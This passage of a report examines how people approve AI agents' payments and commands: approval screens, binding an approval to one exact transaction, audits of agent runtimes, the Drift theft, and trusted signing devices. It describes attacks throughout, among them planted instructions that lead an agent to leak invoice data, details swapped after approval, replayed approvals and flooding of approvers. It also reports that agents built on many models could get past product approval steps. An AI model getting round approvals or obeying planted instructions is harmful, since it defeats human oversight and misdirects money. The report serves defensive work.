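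Volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful proposals when they saw only a short description, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact values. Approvals of harmless proposals fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 90.0%. Adding the values raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 23.4 seconds, which comes to about 12 minutes a day for someone making a hundred approvals. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 31.6. The exact values seem worth the extra time in this setting, although people still approved many harmful proposals with the correct values in front of them.

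A third screen added the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's actions. Approvals of harmful proposals fell to 32.5%, but decisions took 38.6 seconds and the workload score reached 44.3. The fourth screen showed the same information as the third, organized around the proposed action's effects. Volunteers using it approved 24.2% of the harmful proposals and took 33.2 seconds. With only 20 people per screen, the difference in approvals between the last two may be due to chance, but the results suggest that the layout of a full screen matters as well as its length.

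Volunteers have good reason to read carefully in a 20-minute session where half the requests are harmful. A bookkeeper who sees one bad payment a year has much less reason to, so a long screen probably helps her less than it helps them.

Accurate fields can also be useless if the approver can't interpret them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some of these commands were long and complicated, while others were short and looked routine but ran a script whose contents the prompt didn't show. In 80 reports, the user had turned approval off altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

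Fixed code can produce a readable screen without the agent's help. The Ethereum tutorial displays the same currency exchange either as four labeled lines or as one sentence, and in both cases the wallet fills in the values from the transaction. Fixed code can do this for a bank payment too: "Pay 4,200.00 USD to account 5520 8817 3046, which the firm has never paid before." This sentence is as short as the agent's version and includes the facts the agent left out. The code needs a template for each kind of transaction. In cryptocurrency, the ERC-7730 description files supply these templates.

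More detail also gives approvers more to object to. Language models acting as approvers in the ASU study refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the full screen, mostly because it exposed placeholder text that the researchers had put in the test messages.

### Facts that are missing from the fields

Hossain and colleagues designed their study around a problem that no screen showing a single proposal can solve. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it to send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an accurate screen shows nothing suspicious. The approver can discover the problem only by checking the file's contents or the earlier step in which the agent created it.

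The researchers' remedy is a trusted record of where each file came from. Their fourth screen displays a statement, based on this record, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the approver can open the entries that support it. The approver then relies on the record being complete. In a separate test without people, the underlying software flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions as violations, missed seven and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. Marking missing evidence separately is a good choice, because a screen that treats "unknown" as "safe" gives false reassurance.

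A field can also refer to something that may change after approval. A proposal might name a saved payee, "paper supplier", and leave the accounting system to look up the account number at the time of payment. If someone edits the saved entry after the bookkeeper approves, the money goes to a different account, even though the screen matched the proposal exactly. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and proposes a trial run of risky actions to find out what they would do. For payments, the gateway should look up the account number before it builds the screen, and display it there. The same problem affects software projects. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) found that 296 of 542 relevant changes left the approved file as it was and altered another file that the approved run would read.

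### Consent integrity for coding agents

Coding agents are the hardest case for trusted rendering, because they ask to run commands and a command can do almost anything. Weng's paper on "consent integrity", published in June 2026, sets four conditions for a sound approval. A trusted program must work out the description from the action itself. The description must include every fact that matters for security, such as sending data over the network, reading passwords or deleting files permanently. The agent must not be able to draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it. The approval must apply only to that action.

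The second condition can't be fully met. A wallet can decode a token transfer completely, but no program can reliably predict what every other program will do. Weng therefore proposes a weaker goal, in which the software displays every fact it can reliably extract and marks anything else as "uninspectable". It may leave an action unexplained, but it should never present a dangerous one as safe.

In Weng's worked example, the agent describes its action as applying the recommended editor settings. The command is encoded, so a person can't read it. Weng's prototype decodes it and warns that the command will download and run code from the internet.

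Of 22 attacks that Weng had written, the prototype explained 17 and marked the other five as uninspectable. Weng cautions against relying on this result because the same person designed the attacks and the defense. A test of 1,330 commands based on a public catalog of ways to misuse ordinary programs provides stronger evidence. In that test, 10% of the commands passed with no warning, all of them using programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. The prototype named a specific danger in 405 commands and marked 792 as uninspectable, so for two thirds of the commands it flagged, the approver would learn only that the prototype couldn't determine what they did.

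Weng also ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal commands from another public collection. It marked 87% of them as uninspectable, usually because the program wasn't on the trusted list, and let only 4% through without a prompt. It marked fewer of the misuse commands as uninspectable, about 60%. The two collections cover different programs, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the "uninspectable" label would give an approver little reason to think a command was harmful. A user who saw it on most commands would probably stop reading it.

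Weng describes a trade-off that checking commands alone can't avoid. A longer list of trusted tools means fewer prompts but more unnoticed misuse.

Weng's prototype implements only part of the design. It analyzes commands, produces the description and checks that the approved command is the one that runs. It doesn't enforce two conditions that Weng assumed, that every action passes through it and that the agent can't interfere with the screen. The tests used no working agents and no people, and Weng leaves open whether a person would understand an accurate description. Irshad and colleagues did use live language models, running their card in a working browser. ASU enforces the separation with a gateway on another machine. Neither team tested its screen on people.

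Payments come closer to meeting Weng's original four conditions than commands do, because a payment has few fields and their meanings are fixed. ASU uses this by requiring each tool to declare its fields in advance. Tools without a declaration always need approval, and the screen flags them. A call to an unfamiliar smart contract falls between a payment and a command, because the approver's software can decode the fields but may not be able to show what the contract does with them.

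## Making an approval valid for one exact transaction

Even if the screen was accurate and the bookkeeper read it and was right to accept, the money may not leave until seconds or weeks later. In the meantime, someone could change the account number, submit the payment twice, or delay it until a worse time. Binding prevents this by making her approval valid for one exact transaction.

### Four requirements

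A bound approval has to meet four requirements. The table uses the supplier's 25,000 USDC payment to show what could happen if each one were missing.

| The approval must | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Cover every field | The agent replaces the supplier's address after the bookkeeper accepts, and her approval still counts |
| Work only once | The agent retries after a network error, and the supplier receives 50,000 USDC |
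| Expire | The firm pays the invoice by bank transfer instead, and three months later someone submits the approved token payment too |
| Match what executes | The firm's software keeps a correct record of what she accepted, then pays whatever the agent sends next |

The fingerprint, the "used" mark and the deadline have no effect unless a program checks them against the transaction before executing it.

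ASU, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, ties each approval to one exact transaction. When the bookkeeper accepts, her phone signs a value computed from the proposal's fingerprint, an approval number and a random number meant for that approval alone. The gateway keeps its own copy of the proposal, including the expiry time. The agent then submits the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used, in a way that lets only one of two simultaneous requests succeed, and executes its own copy. If the agent sends different details with the number, the gateway detects that the fingerprints differ and pays nothing.

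### How one changed character voids an approval

In the data of the 25,000 USDC payment, the amount appears as 5d21dba00. Changing the first character from 5 to 6 makes the payment 29,294.967296 USDC. Any edit, however small, also changes the transaction hash, on average in about 60 of its 64 characters.

The bookkeeper's signature covers the old hash. If someone attaches that signature to the new transaction, it no longer matches the firm's account, so the network won't move the firm's money. The same happens if someone changes the supplier's address or replaces "transfer" with "approve".

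An ordinary Ethereum signature therefore meets three of the four requirements but lacks an expiry date. It covers every field of the transaction, the sequence number lets the transaction execute only once, and the network checks the signature and sequence number before executing it.

This protection begins only at signing. Suppose the bookkeeper taps "accept" in an accounting app, and a server that holds the firm's key signs the transaction an hour later. The network will accept anything the server signs, so the app has to tie her approval to that exact transaction.

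Programmers must also ensure that the same transaction always produces the same fingerprint. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, rejected every altered action. But it writes decimal numbers the way one programming language does, and three of five sample numbers would have produced a different fingerprint in a checker written in another language. This error is safe but annoying, because the checker would refuse a valid approval.

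The opposite error, where one signature fits two different approvals, is dangerous. If software joins an approval number directly to the next value, approval 12 followed by 3 and approval 1 followed by 23 both become 123. ASU avoids this by signing each value with its label.

Strict binding requires extra approvals. If the network fee rises and the agent has to offer more, the transaction's hash changes and the bookkeeper has to approve it again. When a value can't be known in advance, she can approve a limit instead, such as the minimum of 0.42 WETH in the earlier exchange example. That minimum is a field in the transaction, so her signature covers it.

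### Dynamic linking in European payments

Even before AI agents could make payments, European banks had to tie approvals to specific transactions. For remote electronic payments, Article 97(2) of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication, a check that uses at least two independent proofs of identity. The check must link the payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee", which the EU calls dynamic linking.

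Article 5 of a 2018 regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment company to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The company must generate an authentication code specific to both, and the code it accepts must match the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. Kodathala and colleagues explain that any change to either must invalidate the code.

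Suppose the bookkeeper pays the $4,200 invoice through a European bank. Her banking app shows the amount and the payee, and when she approves with her fingerprint, it computes a code from both. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment it is about to send. If an agent has changed $4,200 to $42,000 since she approved, the codes differ and the bank refuses the payment.

The rule covers less than full binding does. Amount and payee are usually enough for a bank transfer, which has few other fields that matter, but they aren't enough for a cryptocurrency transaction. A code tied only to 25,000 USDC and the supplier's address would remain valid if someone changed the transfer to an "approve" call with the same amount and address.

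The EU is now replacing the directive. The Commission proposed a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, and negotiators held their last political meeting in November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the regulation will harmonize the rules on strong authentication. The regulation will apply directly in every member state (PwC, 2026), and most of the accompanying technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force. Article 5 is this kind of standard.

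Berryman (2026) found in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council had adopted both texts on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. Neither was law yet, because the Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the delay between publication and application is 18 to 21 months. Even if the EU published the regulation in December 2026, its measures would not apply before mid-2028. Until then, banks have to follow the 2018 version of dynamic linking.

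The present rules predate payment agents and assume that the payer learns the amount and payee of each payment. This assumption suits a bookkeeper who approves a fully specified transfer, but it fits standing permission badly, because the agent may choose the amount and payee days after she consented.

*The EBA advises national authorities on actions to take* (European Banking Authority, 2026) treats some transfers of electronic money tokens by cryptocurrency companies as payment services under the current directive. But the directive's authentication duties apply to payment companies, so a firm that signs a token payment with its own hardware wallet has no such company to check the link between the approval and the transaction.

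The Euro Banking Association (2026), a similarly named industry body, examined AI agents specifically, in uses such as purchasing and cash management. It recommended "human in command" checkpoints at critical decisions, explicit limits on what agents may decide, and a clear allocation of liability. These recommendations have no legal force and do not specify exactly what an approval at a checkpoint should cover.

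### What ten agent runtimes do with an approval

Many companies build their agents on a runtime, ready-made software that runs the agent, pauses it for approval and resumes it afterwards. The ten toolkits and programs whose approval screens Kodathala and colleagues examined are runtimes. In the same audit, they tested all of them except OpenClaw, using a simple stand-in for the language model so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behavior. Some runtimes offer two ways of asking a person for approval and one offers none, so the number of approval mechanisms differs from the number of runtimes.

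To test binding, the researchers asked who could change an action after approval. An approver who edits the details herself is using the system as intended. A mechanism passed if it withstood both a program that can resume the paused agent and a program that can write to the storage where the paused agent is saved. It passed in part if it withstood only the first. The researchers could measure eight mechanisms.

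| Mechanism and version | Could the details change after approval? | Could one approval execute twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | No | Yes, after a rollback |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval of code | No | No |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | No | Does not apply |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Only through the stored session | Yes, after a rollback |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback |
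| Agno 3.1.3 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before each tool | Yes, through a later add-on (low severity) | No |

Of the eight systems, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever details the paused run contains when it resumes. While a payment agent built on either one waits for a bookkeeper's approval, someone with access to the paused run can replace the account number, and her approval then releases the altered payment. The OpenAI toolkit ties each request to one set of details and rejects a resumed run whose details differ. MCP passed because the tool's operator keeps the details on its own server, although MCP's forms could still show identical text for two different payments.

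Accessing a paused run usually requires access to the company's systems. An attacker who has taken over the agent's software may already have that access, because the approval step in these runtimes generally runs in the same process as the agent.

In the right-hand column, a rollback means restoring the agent's saved state from an earlier moment, as a company might do after a crash. Five mechanisms stored the record of a used approval only in the agent's state, so the rollback erased it and the action ran a second time. A payment company could prevent this by storing these records where a rollback of the agent doesn't change them.

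None of the seven mechanisms tested for a limit on repeated requests had one. In the five with a built-in pause, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. Without a limit, an agent can keep requesting a bad payment until the approver accepts it by mistake. ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, and blocks a requester after three refusals. Flooding the approver with requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with these limits, compared with 100% without them. The approver in these trials was a program that overlooks differences at assumed rates.

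The audit includes one before-and-after comparison. Adithyan Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) had reported that Agno allowed substitution after approval in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9 and two later versions, and found that substitution still worked in 3.1.3, the latest they tested. Agno's makers had fixed simple reuse, so presenting the same approval twice no longer executed the action twice, but the rollback still executed it twice.

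The researchers did not contact the makers before publishing. They warn that results may change with the next release, so the table gives version numbers. A company that uses one of these runtimes can close several of the gaps itself by giving each approval its own one-time number and letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent.

### Testing and proving ASU's binding

Kodathala and colleagues then measured how well binding works against four attacks that begin after the person has approved the action. In the first, the agent changes the details of the approved action. In the second, it reuses an approval, so that an $80 payment executes twice. The third attack applies a standing grant to a new recipient, and the fourth redirects a file shortcut to a different file.

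When approvals covered only the session, all four attacks succeeded in every trial. None succeeded against ASU. Ordinary one-time codes, the short codes that an approver copies from a phone, stopped the reuse of an old approval. They did not stop the attacks that changed details or swapped the shortcut, because such a code isn't tied to any particular action.

The result is true almost by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because nothing prevents an approval that doesn't name a transaction from being used for another. The trials mainly show that ASU's code works as designed. They also suggest that binding an approval to a transaction is more dependable than the approval screen, because binding doesn't rely on anyone's attention once the person has decided.

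The Tamarin analysis, which covered any number of sessions, provides stronger evidence. The researchers assumed a hostile agent that could request any transaction, write any explanation and read everything the gateway sent back.

| What they proved | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| A transaction executes only if the person accepted that same transaction beforehand | All three |
| The person's phone signed the fingerprint of the transaction that executes | Closed registration |
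| One approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| Anyone with the person's public key can check which fingerprint the phone signed | Closed registration |
| A standing grant pays only the accepted recipient, up to the accepted amount | All three |

The first assumption is the one already described, that the person decides from the trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.

The second, closed registration, means that only the phone's owner can register its first signing key with the gateway. If the agent could register a key before the bookkeeper did, it could approve its own payments with valid signatures. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, delivered through a channel the agent can't access, before it accepts anyone's first key.

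The third assumption is that the approval page shows the payment the phone will sign. The phone doesn't display the value it signs, so the bookkeeper couldn't tell from the phone if the page showed her one payment and had the phone sign another. ASU's gateway supplies the page and the agent can't alter it, but someone who took over the gateway could.

The researchers also removed each of the three assumptions in turn, and each time Tamarin found the attack they expected. A copy of the design is therefore open to attack if any of these assumptions does not hold.

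The Tamarin proof covers a model of ASU, so it is weaker than a proof about the software. The gateway itself is about 5,600 lines of Python, which could contain mistakes. The model also leaves out expiry, because the researchers reasoned that a fresh number for each approval already prevents reuse. It does, but it doesn't stop someone from keeping an unused approval for weeks.

### Drift and the approvals that stayed valid

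On April 1, 2026, thieves used approvals they had stored in advance to steal about $285 million from Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain.

A multisignature wallet called the Security Council controlled Drift's settings. Any two of its five members could change who administered the service, and the change took effect at once.

A Solana transaction normally refers to a recent block of the ledger and expires within minutes if nobody submits it. For people who sign offline or want to submit later, Solana offers a "durable nonce", which replaces the reference to a recent block with a value kept in a separate account. The signed transaction stays valid until that value changes. A signer who changes their mind can't withdraw the signature, and only whoever controls that account can cancel the transaction, by changing the value.

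BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the theft from the public ledger and Drift's own timeline. The security company published it two days afterwards, before Drift had released a full post-mortem. These events are on record:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11 | The attacker creates a token called CVT, and later trades it back and forth to give it a price history near $1 |
| March 23 | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attacker |
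| March 27 | Drift replaces a council member, which voids signatures collected under the old council |
| March 30 | A new durable nonce account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
| April 1 | Two stored transactions make the attacker Drift's administrator, and 31 withdrawals follow in about 12 minutes |

As administrator, the attacker made Drift accept CVT as security for loans, set the token's price far too high, and loosened the limits on withdrawals. The attacker then deposited large amounts of the nearly worthless token and withdrew real assets.

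BlockSec inferred other parts of what happened. It attributes the two signatures to phishing or misleading requests and concludes that nobody stole the members' keys. The ledger records valid signatures, but not what the signers saw or believed. BlockSec also infers from the March 30 account that the attacker had already regained two approvals, but that account belonged to only one member. The execution on April 1 is firmer evidence because it required two approvals.

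The attacker acted about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. BlockSec takes this as a sign that the attacker was watching and waited until the system was working normally. It also suggests that the change of council helped the attacker, because members expect unusual signing requests during a handover. Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be confirmed from the ledger.

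The stored approvals met three of the four requirements and lacked only an expiry. They covered the exact instructions, each worked once, and the network checked them at execution. With ordinary transactions, which expire, the attacker would have had to obtain both signatures and use them within minutes.

An expiry date might not have protected Drift, though. When the new council voided the first set of signatures, the attacker apparently replaced them within five days, and might also have been able to meet a shorter deadline. BlockSec puts more emphasis on a delay before major changes take effect. If a new administrator had needed to wait a day, the other members could have seen the change on the ledger and stopped it. BlockSec also recommends a higher signing threshold and approvals that members can revoke.

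### When the approved item stays the same and its effect changes

At Drift, the attacker executed exactly what the members had signed. Binding an approval to an item is harder when the item stays the same but something it depends on changes.

Suppose the bookkeeper approves the instruction "pay everyone listed in the March payroll spreadsheet". If someone then changes an employee's account number in the spreadsheet, the instruction's fingerprint stays the same, so a check of the instruction alone still passes. The previous section described a smaller version of this problem, in which a saved payee's account number changes after approval.

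Hossen studied the problem in software projects, where people approve a file of commands that reads other files. He copied a public project in which one file contains the rules for judging proposed changes and a second holds the settings those rules use. After the first file was approved, he edited one line of the second, lowering the number of people who must approve high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file still passed. The equivalent in a payment system would be changing the threshold above which the bookkeeper sees a payment.

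Such changes don't require an attacker. Of the 542 changes that mattered, 296 left the approved file untouched, and all 296 were routine work. They came from 20 public projects, though, and three of those accounted for 203 of the 296. Hossen's 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 36% to 71%, so the data don't support a more precise estimate than "roughly half".

He proposes binding the approval to what he calls the authority set, which is every file in the project that the run is configured to read. An approval has "authority-set integrity" when it covers all of these files. Ideally it covers no others, so that unrelated edits don't void it. In the payroll example, the set would contain the instruction and the spreadsheet.

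The simplest alternative is to approve a snapshot of the whole project and run exactly that. This works well for a single run but not for a standing approval, because any edit to the project ends the approval. With approval tied to the authority set instead, the approver in Hossen's 20 projects would have had to approve again after about one change in ten.

The difficult part is listing the files. In June 2026, Hossen asked two coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to do this. They computed the fingerprint correctly in 61 of 62 usable runs, and in 59 their lists included every file that mattered. But in 16 runs on the same task they produced five different lists, and in two of those runs the agent left out all 42 files that determined what the task would create. Newer models may be more consistent, but with any model, the fingerprint of an incomplete list looks just as valid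 to the approver as that of a complete one.

Hossen therefore recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal. The program that checks the approval should compute the fingerprint itself and take the list from a source it can verify. That source might be the tool's record of what it reads, a list that people maintain and review, or a rule that covers an entire folder. The program also has to run the same copy of the files that it checked, or someone could change them between the check and the run.

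Some software makers have adopted part of this. Cursor, a code editor, used to ask people to approve a connection to an outside tool once, then accepted later changes to the connection's settings without asking again. It now asks for approval again when the settings change.

The remedy for the saved payee also works for payroll payments. If the gateway turns the payroll instruction into a list of individual payments before requesting approval, the approval covers the account numbers, and later edits to the spreadsheet have no effect.

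This doesn't work for things the firm doesn't control. The hash of a cryptocurrency transaction covers the address of the contract it calls but not the contract's code, so if the owner replaces the code, earlier approvals remain valid. The hash also doesn't cover prices or account balances. The only remaining protection is a condition that the contract checks as it runs, such as the 0.42 WETH minimum, and the transaction has to include it before the approver signs.

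## Showing and signing on a device the agent cannot reach

Binding ensures that the executed transaction is the one somebody accepted, but not that the bookkeeper accepted it herself or that the screen she read was genuine. Both depend on where the approval happens, because an agent that controls the screen can change what she reads, and one that controls the button can press it for her.

### Four places to approve a payment

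Kodathala and colleagues compare approval to two-factor login. A password and a one-time code are meant to be independent, but if someone types both into a fake website, the thief gets both. Similarly, an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval itself.

| Where she approves | Who controls the display | Who controls the button | Where the key is | What defeats it |
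|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's chat | The agent | Anyone who can write in the chat | There is none | A misled agent |
| A protected window on the same computer | A separate program, guarded by the operating system | The same program | On the computer, if there is one | Takeover of the computer |
| A phone | The phone's system and the app or web page | The phone's system, or a fingerprint sensor wired to secure hardware | In the phone's secure hardware | Takeover of the phone, or a dishonest page |
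| A hardware wallet | The wallet's own software | The wallet's own buttons or touchscreen | In the wallet's secure chip, with a backup on paper | Tampering, theft of the backup, or a transaction it can't display readably |

Chat approval can fail even without a break-in. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse agents. In one case, an agent sensibly asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, but a person who did not own the agent had requested the reset and confirmed it twice in the same conversation. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email but then tried to verify their owner by asking an account that might have been compromised.

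A protected window stops an agent that has read a planted instruction and has only its ordinary tools. A separate program draws the window from the proposal's fields, and the operating system prevents the agent from covering or clicking it. Malware that takes over the computer can still cover the window and click it.

An agent that runs only on a laptop cannot reach a phone, but some agents operate phones. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents commonly use accessibility tools, which can read other apps' windows and simulate taps. A fingerprint is harder to simulate because the sensor sends its reading to secure hardware without passing it through the apps.

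An AI agent cannot run on a hardware wallet. On two of Ledger's touchscreen models, the Flex and the Stax, the secure chip drives the screen directly. On the older Nano X, a second chip manages the screen and buttons, and the secure chip checks the second chip's software each time the device starts.

### What a passkey signs

Many people already carry a device that can sign approvals, because phones store passkeys. A passkey is a signing key that works for one website and is unlocked with the owner's fingerprint, face or PIN. When the owner logs in, the website sends a one-time value called a challenge, and the phone signs it together with the website's address. A fake website therefore can't collect a signature that the real one would accept.

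ASU uses ordinary passkeys to bind its approvals, by building the proposal's fingerprint into the challenge.

But the phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so ASU's security proof has to assume an honest approval page. If the page shows the bookkeeper a $4,200 payment to the paper supplier but sends her phone the challenge for a $42,000 payment to a stranger, her fingerprint approves the payment to the stranger. Checking the website's address doesn't help when attackers have altered the genuine site, as they did before the Bybit theft.

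A hardware wallet receives the whole transaction, decodes the fields with its own software, and displays them. When the owner presses the button, the wallet signs the same data. If her computer has substituted a stranger's address, that address appears on the wallet's screen.

Passkey devices could work this way too. The Wultra Talisman, which banks and other companies issue to their customers, stores passkeys and has its own screen and keypad. The bank writes the payment details into the challenge, and the device displays them and signs after the customer enters her PIN. A USB security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey, protects its private key just as well, but the customer has to rely on the computer's screen to see what she is approving.

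### Why approval can't depend on the agent's computer alone

Breckenridge and colleagues found in experiments that agents built on many current models could sometimes bypass the approval steps of existing products. They then asked which arrangements of people, computers and devices could make an approval step secure even if the agent had taken over the user's computer. They call such an approval "inalienable", meaning that nothing can remove it.

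The basic model has a person, a computer that the agent fully controls, and a service, such as a bank, that carries out whatever the person approves. All messages between the person and the service pass through the computer. During enrollment, the service obtains a value *vk* for checking later approvals. Each approval of a message *m* should give the service a proof π, which it tests by computing Verify(*vk*, *m*, π). The result is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.

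The researchers require two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person approves *m*, the service obtains a proof for which Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1.
- **Approval-binding:** whatever the agent does, if it can produce a message *m* and a proof π for which Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1, then the person received a request for *m* and approved it.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can satisfy both completeness and approval-binding when all messages pass through the agent's computer. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bank can satisfy completeness by accepting every payment or approval-binding by refusing every payment.

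To see why, suppose the protocol is complete. It specifies how the bookkeeper should respond to each message, so the agent can write a program that responds the same way. The agent sends the program every message meant for her, including those during enrollment. The agent then requests a payment to a stranger and has the program approve it.

The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received if the bookkeeper had taken part and approved. Completeness requires the bank to accept in that case, so it must also accept here. But the bookkeeper never saw a request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

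The argument assumes that the bookkeeper starts with no secret that the agent lacks. In practice she might have agreed on a password with the bank at a branch. In the model, the branch would count as a trusted party outside the computer, so this isn't a counterexample. A password also gives limited protection, because the agent can reuse it once she types it into the computer, and it doesn't identify the payment she meant to approve.

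The theorem, which Breckenridge and colleagues call straightforward, adapts a 2015 argument by Basin and colleagues about communication between people and servers. It assumes that the agent fully controls the computer it runs on. This is a strong assumption, since most agents don't. If the operating system keeps the agent away from a protected window, that window is a trusted party and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Breckenridge and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that agents have already escaped their restrictions through misconfigured software.

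### What a trusted device must add

Adding a trusted device makes a secure protocol possible only if the device has suitable connections to both the person and the service. The researchers prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

1. The device can show the person something the agent can't read, or receive something from her that the agent can't forge.
2. The device can send the service something the agent can't forge, or receive something from it that the agent can't read.

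The first condition allows two designs. The device could display "25,000 USDC to the supplier's address" with a secret code, which the bookkeeper types into her computer if she agrees. The agent can't enter the code itself because it hasn't seen it. Or the device could display the payment and sign it when she presses a button. Pressing a button doesn't identify which payment she means to approve, so this design also needs a screen that the agent can't imitate, which rules out passkey devices without a screen.

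Because of the second condition, the device has to prove where its key was made. Suppose the bookkeeper registers a new device with the bank through her computer. The device sends its public key, but the agent replaces it with its own. The bank would then accept the agent's signatures as hers.

Attestation prevents this substitution. Each device can certify, under the manufacturer's signature, that it generated a particular key internally and whether anyone can copy that key out. The bank checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key. An agent that made its key in ordinary software has no such certificate.

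The certificate shows that the key is in a genuine device, but not whose device it is. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the bank has established the owner separately, perhaps by enrolling the device before the agent gained control of the computer. Otherwise an attacker who bought a genuine device could try to register it in the bookkeeper's name.

The researchers also consider owners who would share their keys. A bookkeeper tired of constant requests might copy her key to the agent and later blame the agent for a bad payment. The researchers call an approval system "weak" if it works only when the owner doesn't share her key, and "strong" if she can't hand over the power to approve even when she wants to. A strong system requires a key that she can't copy. Few of the devices they examined qualified as strong.

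| Device or method | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Strong | It has its own screen and keypad, and a certified key that can't leave it |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex and Stax | Strong, with a purpose-built app | The app can use a certified key that stays in the secure chip |
| Bank card reader with a keypad | Weak | The owner could leave her card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
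| Security key without a screen | Neither | It can't show what it signs |
| Duo, a login approval app | Neither | The service gets no proof of where the key was made |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Neither | The code doesn't identify the payment |
| Code sent by text message or email | Neither | There is no protected screen or key |

These ratings measure what a service can verify, so a product with a low rating can still be useful. The researchers say a bank that trusts Duo to run its checks honestly could get strong approval from an Android phone, but would have no proof to show anyone else. They also note that Ledger doesn't currently ship an app that gives this kind of approval.

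### The Countersign prototype

To show that existing devices can meet both conditions, Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, which has apps for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. They tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. The core of the service is about 1,000 lines of code, and each app is about 150.

During enrollment, an Android phone creates a signing key in secure hardware and sends the service the matching public key with a certificate from Google's system. The certificate shows that the signing key can't leave the hardware and that every use requires a fingerprint or similar check. For each approval, the app displays the service's message, the user scans her fingerprint, and the phone uses the key to sign the exact text on the screen.

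The phone's secure hardware can confirm that the fingerprint matched but not what the screen showed. The service therefore also asks Google to confirm at every approval that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. The app blocks other apps from drawing over its window. Malware that took over the operating system after the phone last started could still go undetected by Google's check.

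The iPhone version requires more trust and is strong only if the operating system is intact. Apple can certify that the app is genuine but doesn't tell the service whether someone has removed the operating system's restrictions. Apple also can't certify that the key requires a face or fingerprint check, so the service has to rely on the app for that.

The Ledger version avoids both problems because the wallet has its own screen. A Nano X owner presses both buttons to approve, and a Flex or Stax owner holds a finger on the touchscreen.

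Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, that was closer to a hardware wallet's screen. Secure hardware drew the approval prompt and signed a hash of what it displayed, so apps did not have to rely on the rest of the phone. The feature is now deprecated because few developers adopted it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues would like it to return.

Countersign has no way to back up its key, because a backup would let the owner hand the key to an agent. Anyone who loses the device has to enroll a new one, and the bank must check again that it is enrolling the right person. Banks and wallet companies would also have to change their systems to accept Countersign's approvals.

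The Countersign paper doesn't study how a service should word its messages or whether people read them. It acknowledges that Countersign gives evidence of approval but not of "due attention". Countersign would stop an agent from approving a payment by itself, but a bookkeeper who taps through every request would still approve the agent's bad ones.

### When a second device makes no difference

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU's phone approval with a protected window on the agent's own computer. Both showed the same screen, built from the proposal's fields. The researchers ran 28 attack scenarios with five kinds of simulated approver. The phone and the window let through the same share of attacks in 137 of the 140 combinations. Their results were also identical in every test based on AgentDojo.

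The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version let the approver create a standing grant, a feature unrelated to the phone itself. The grant helped one program and hurt a more careless one.

The researchers report this as a negative result but explain that the tests could hardly have come out differently. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so the window was always accurate. The result is therefore no evidence that a window would stay accurate on a computer infected with malware. But it suggests that a firm worried mainly about planted instructions could get most of the benefit of a second device from a window, provided the agent can't reach it.

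They favor the phone for two other reasons. Code that takes over the computer can reach an approval window there but not a signing key on the phone. The phone's signature also gives the firm a record that an outsider can check, whereas the window in their tests produced no signature. They did not test whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

The thefts from Bybit and Radiant Capital show that a second device does not always help, since the approvers' hardware wallets signed the attackers' transactions.

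### What the device can show

A wallet with a small screen has to spread a long transaction over several pages, and a full address may take up most of one. Showing only the payee and the amount would save space, but the simulated approver in the ASU tests let more attacks through when it saw only those. The tests did not vary screen size, so they don't measure how much people miss on a small device.

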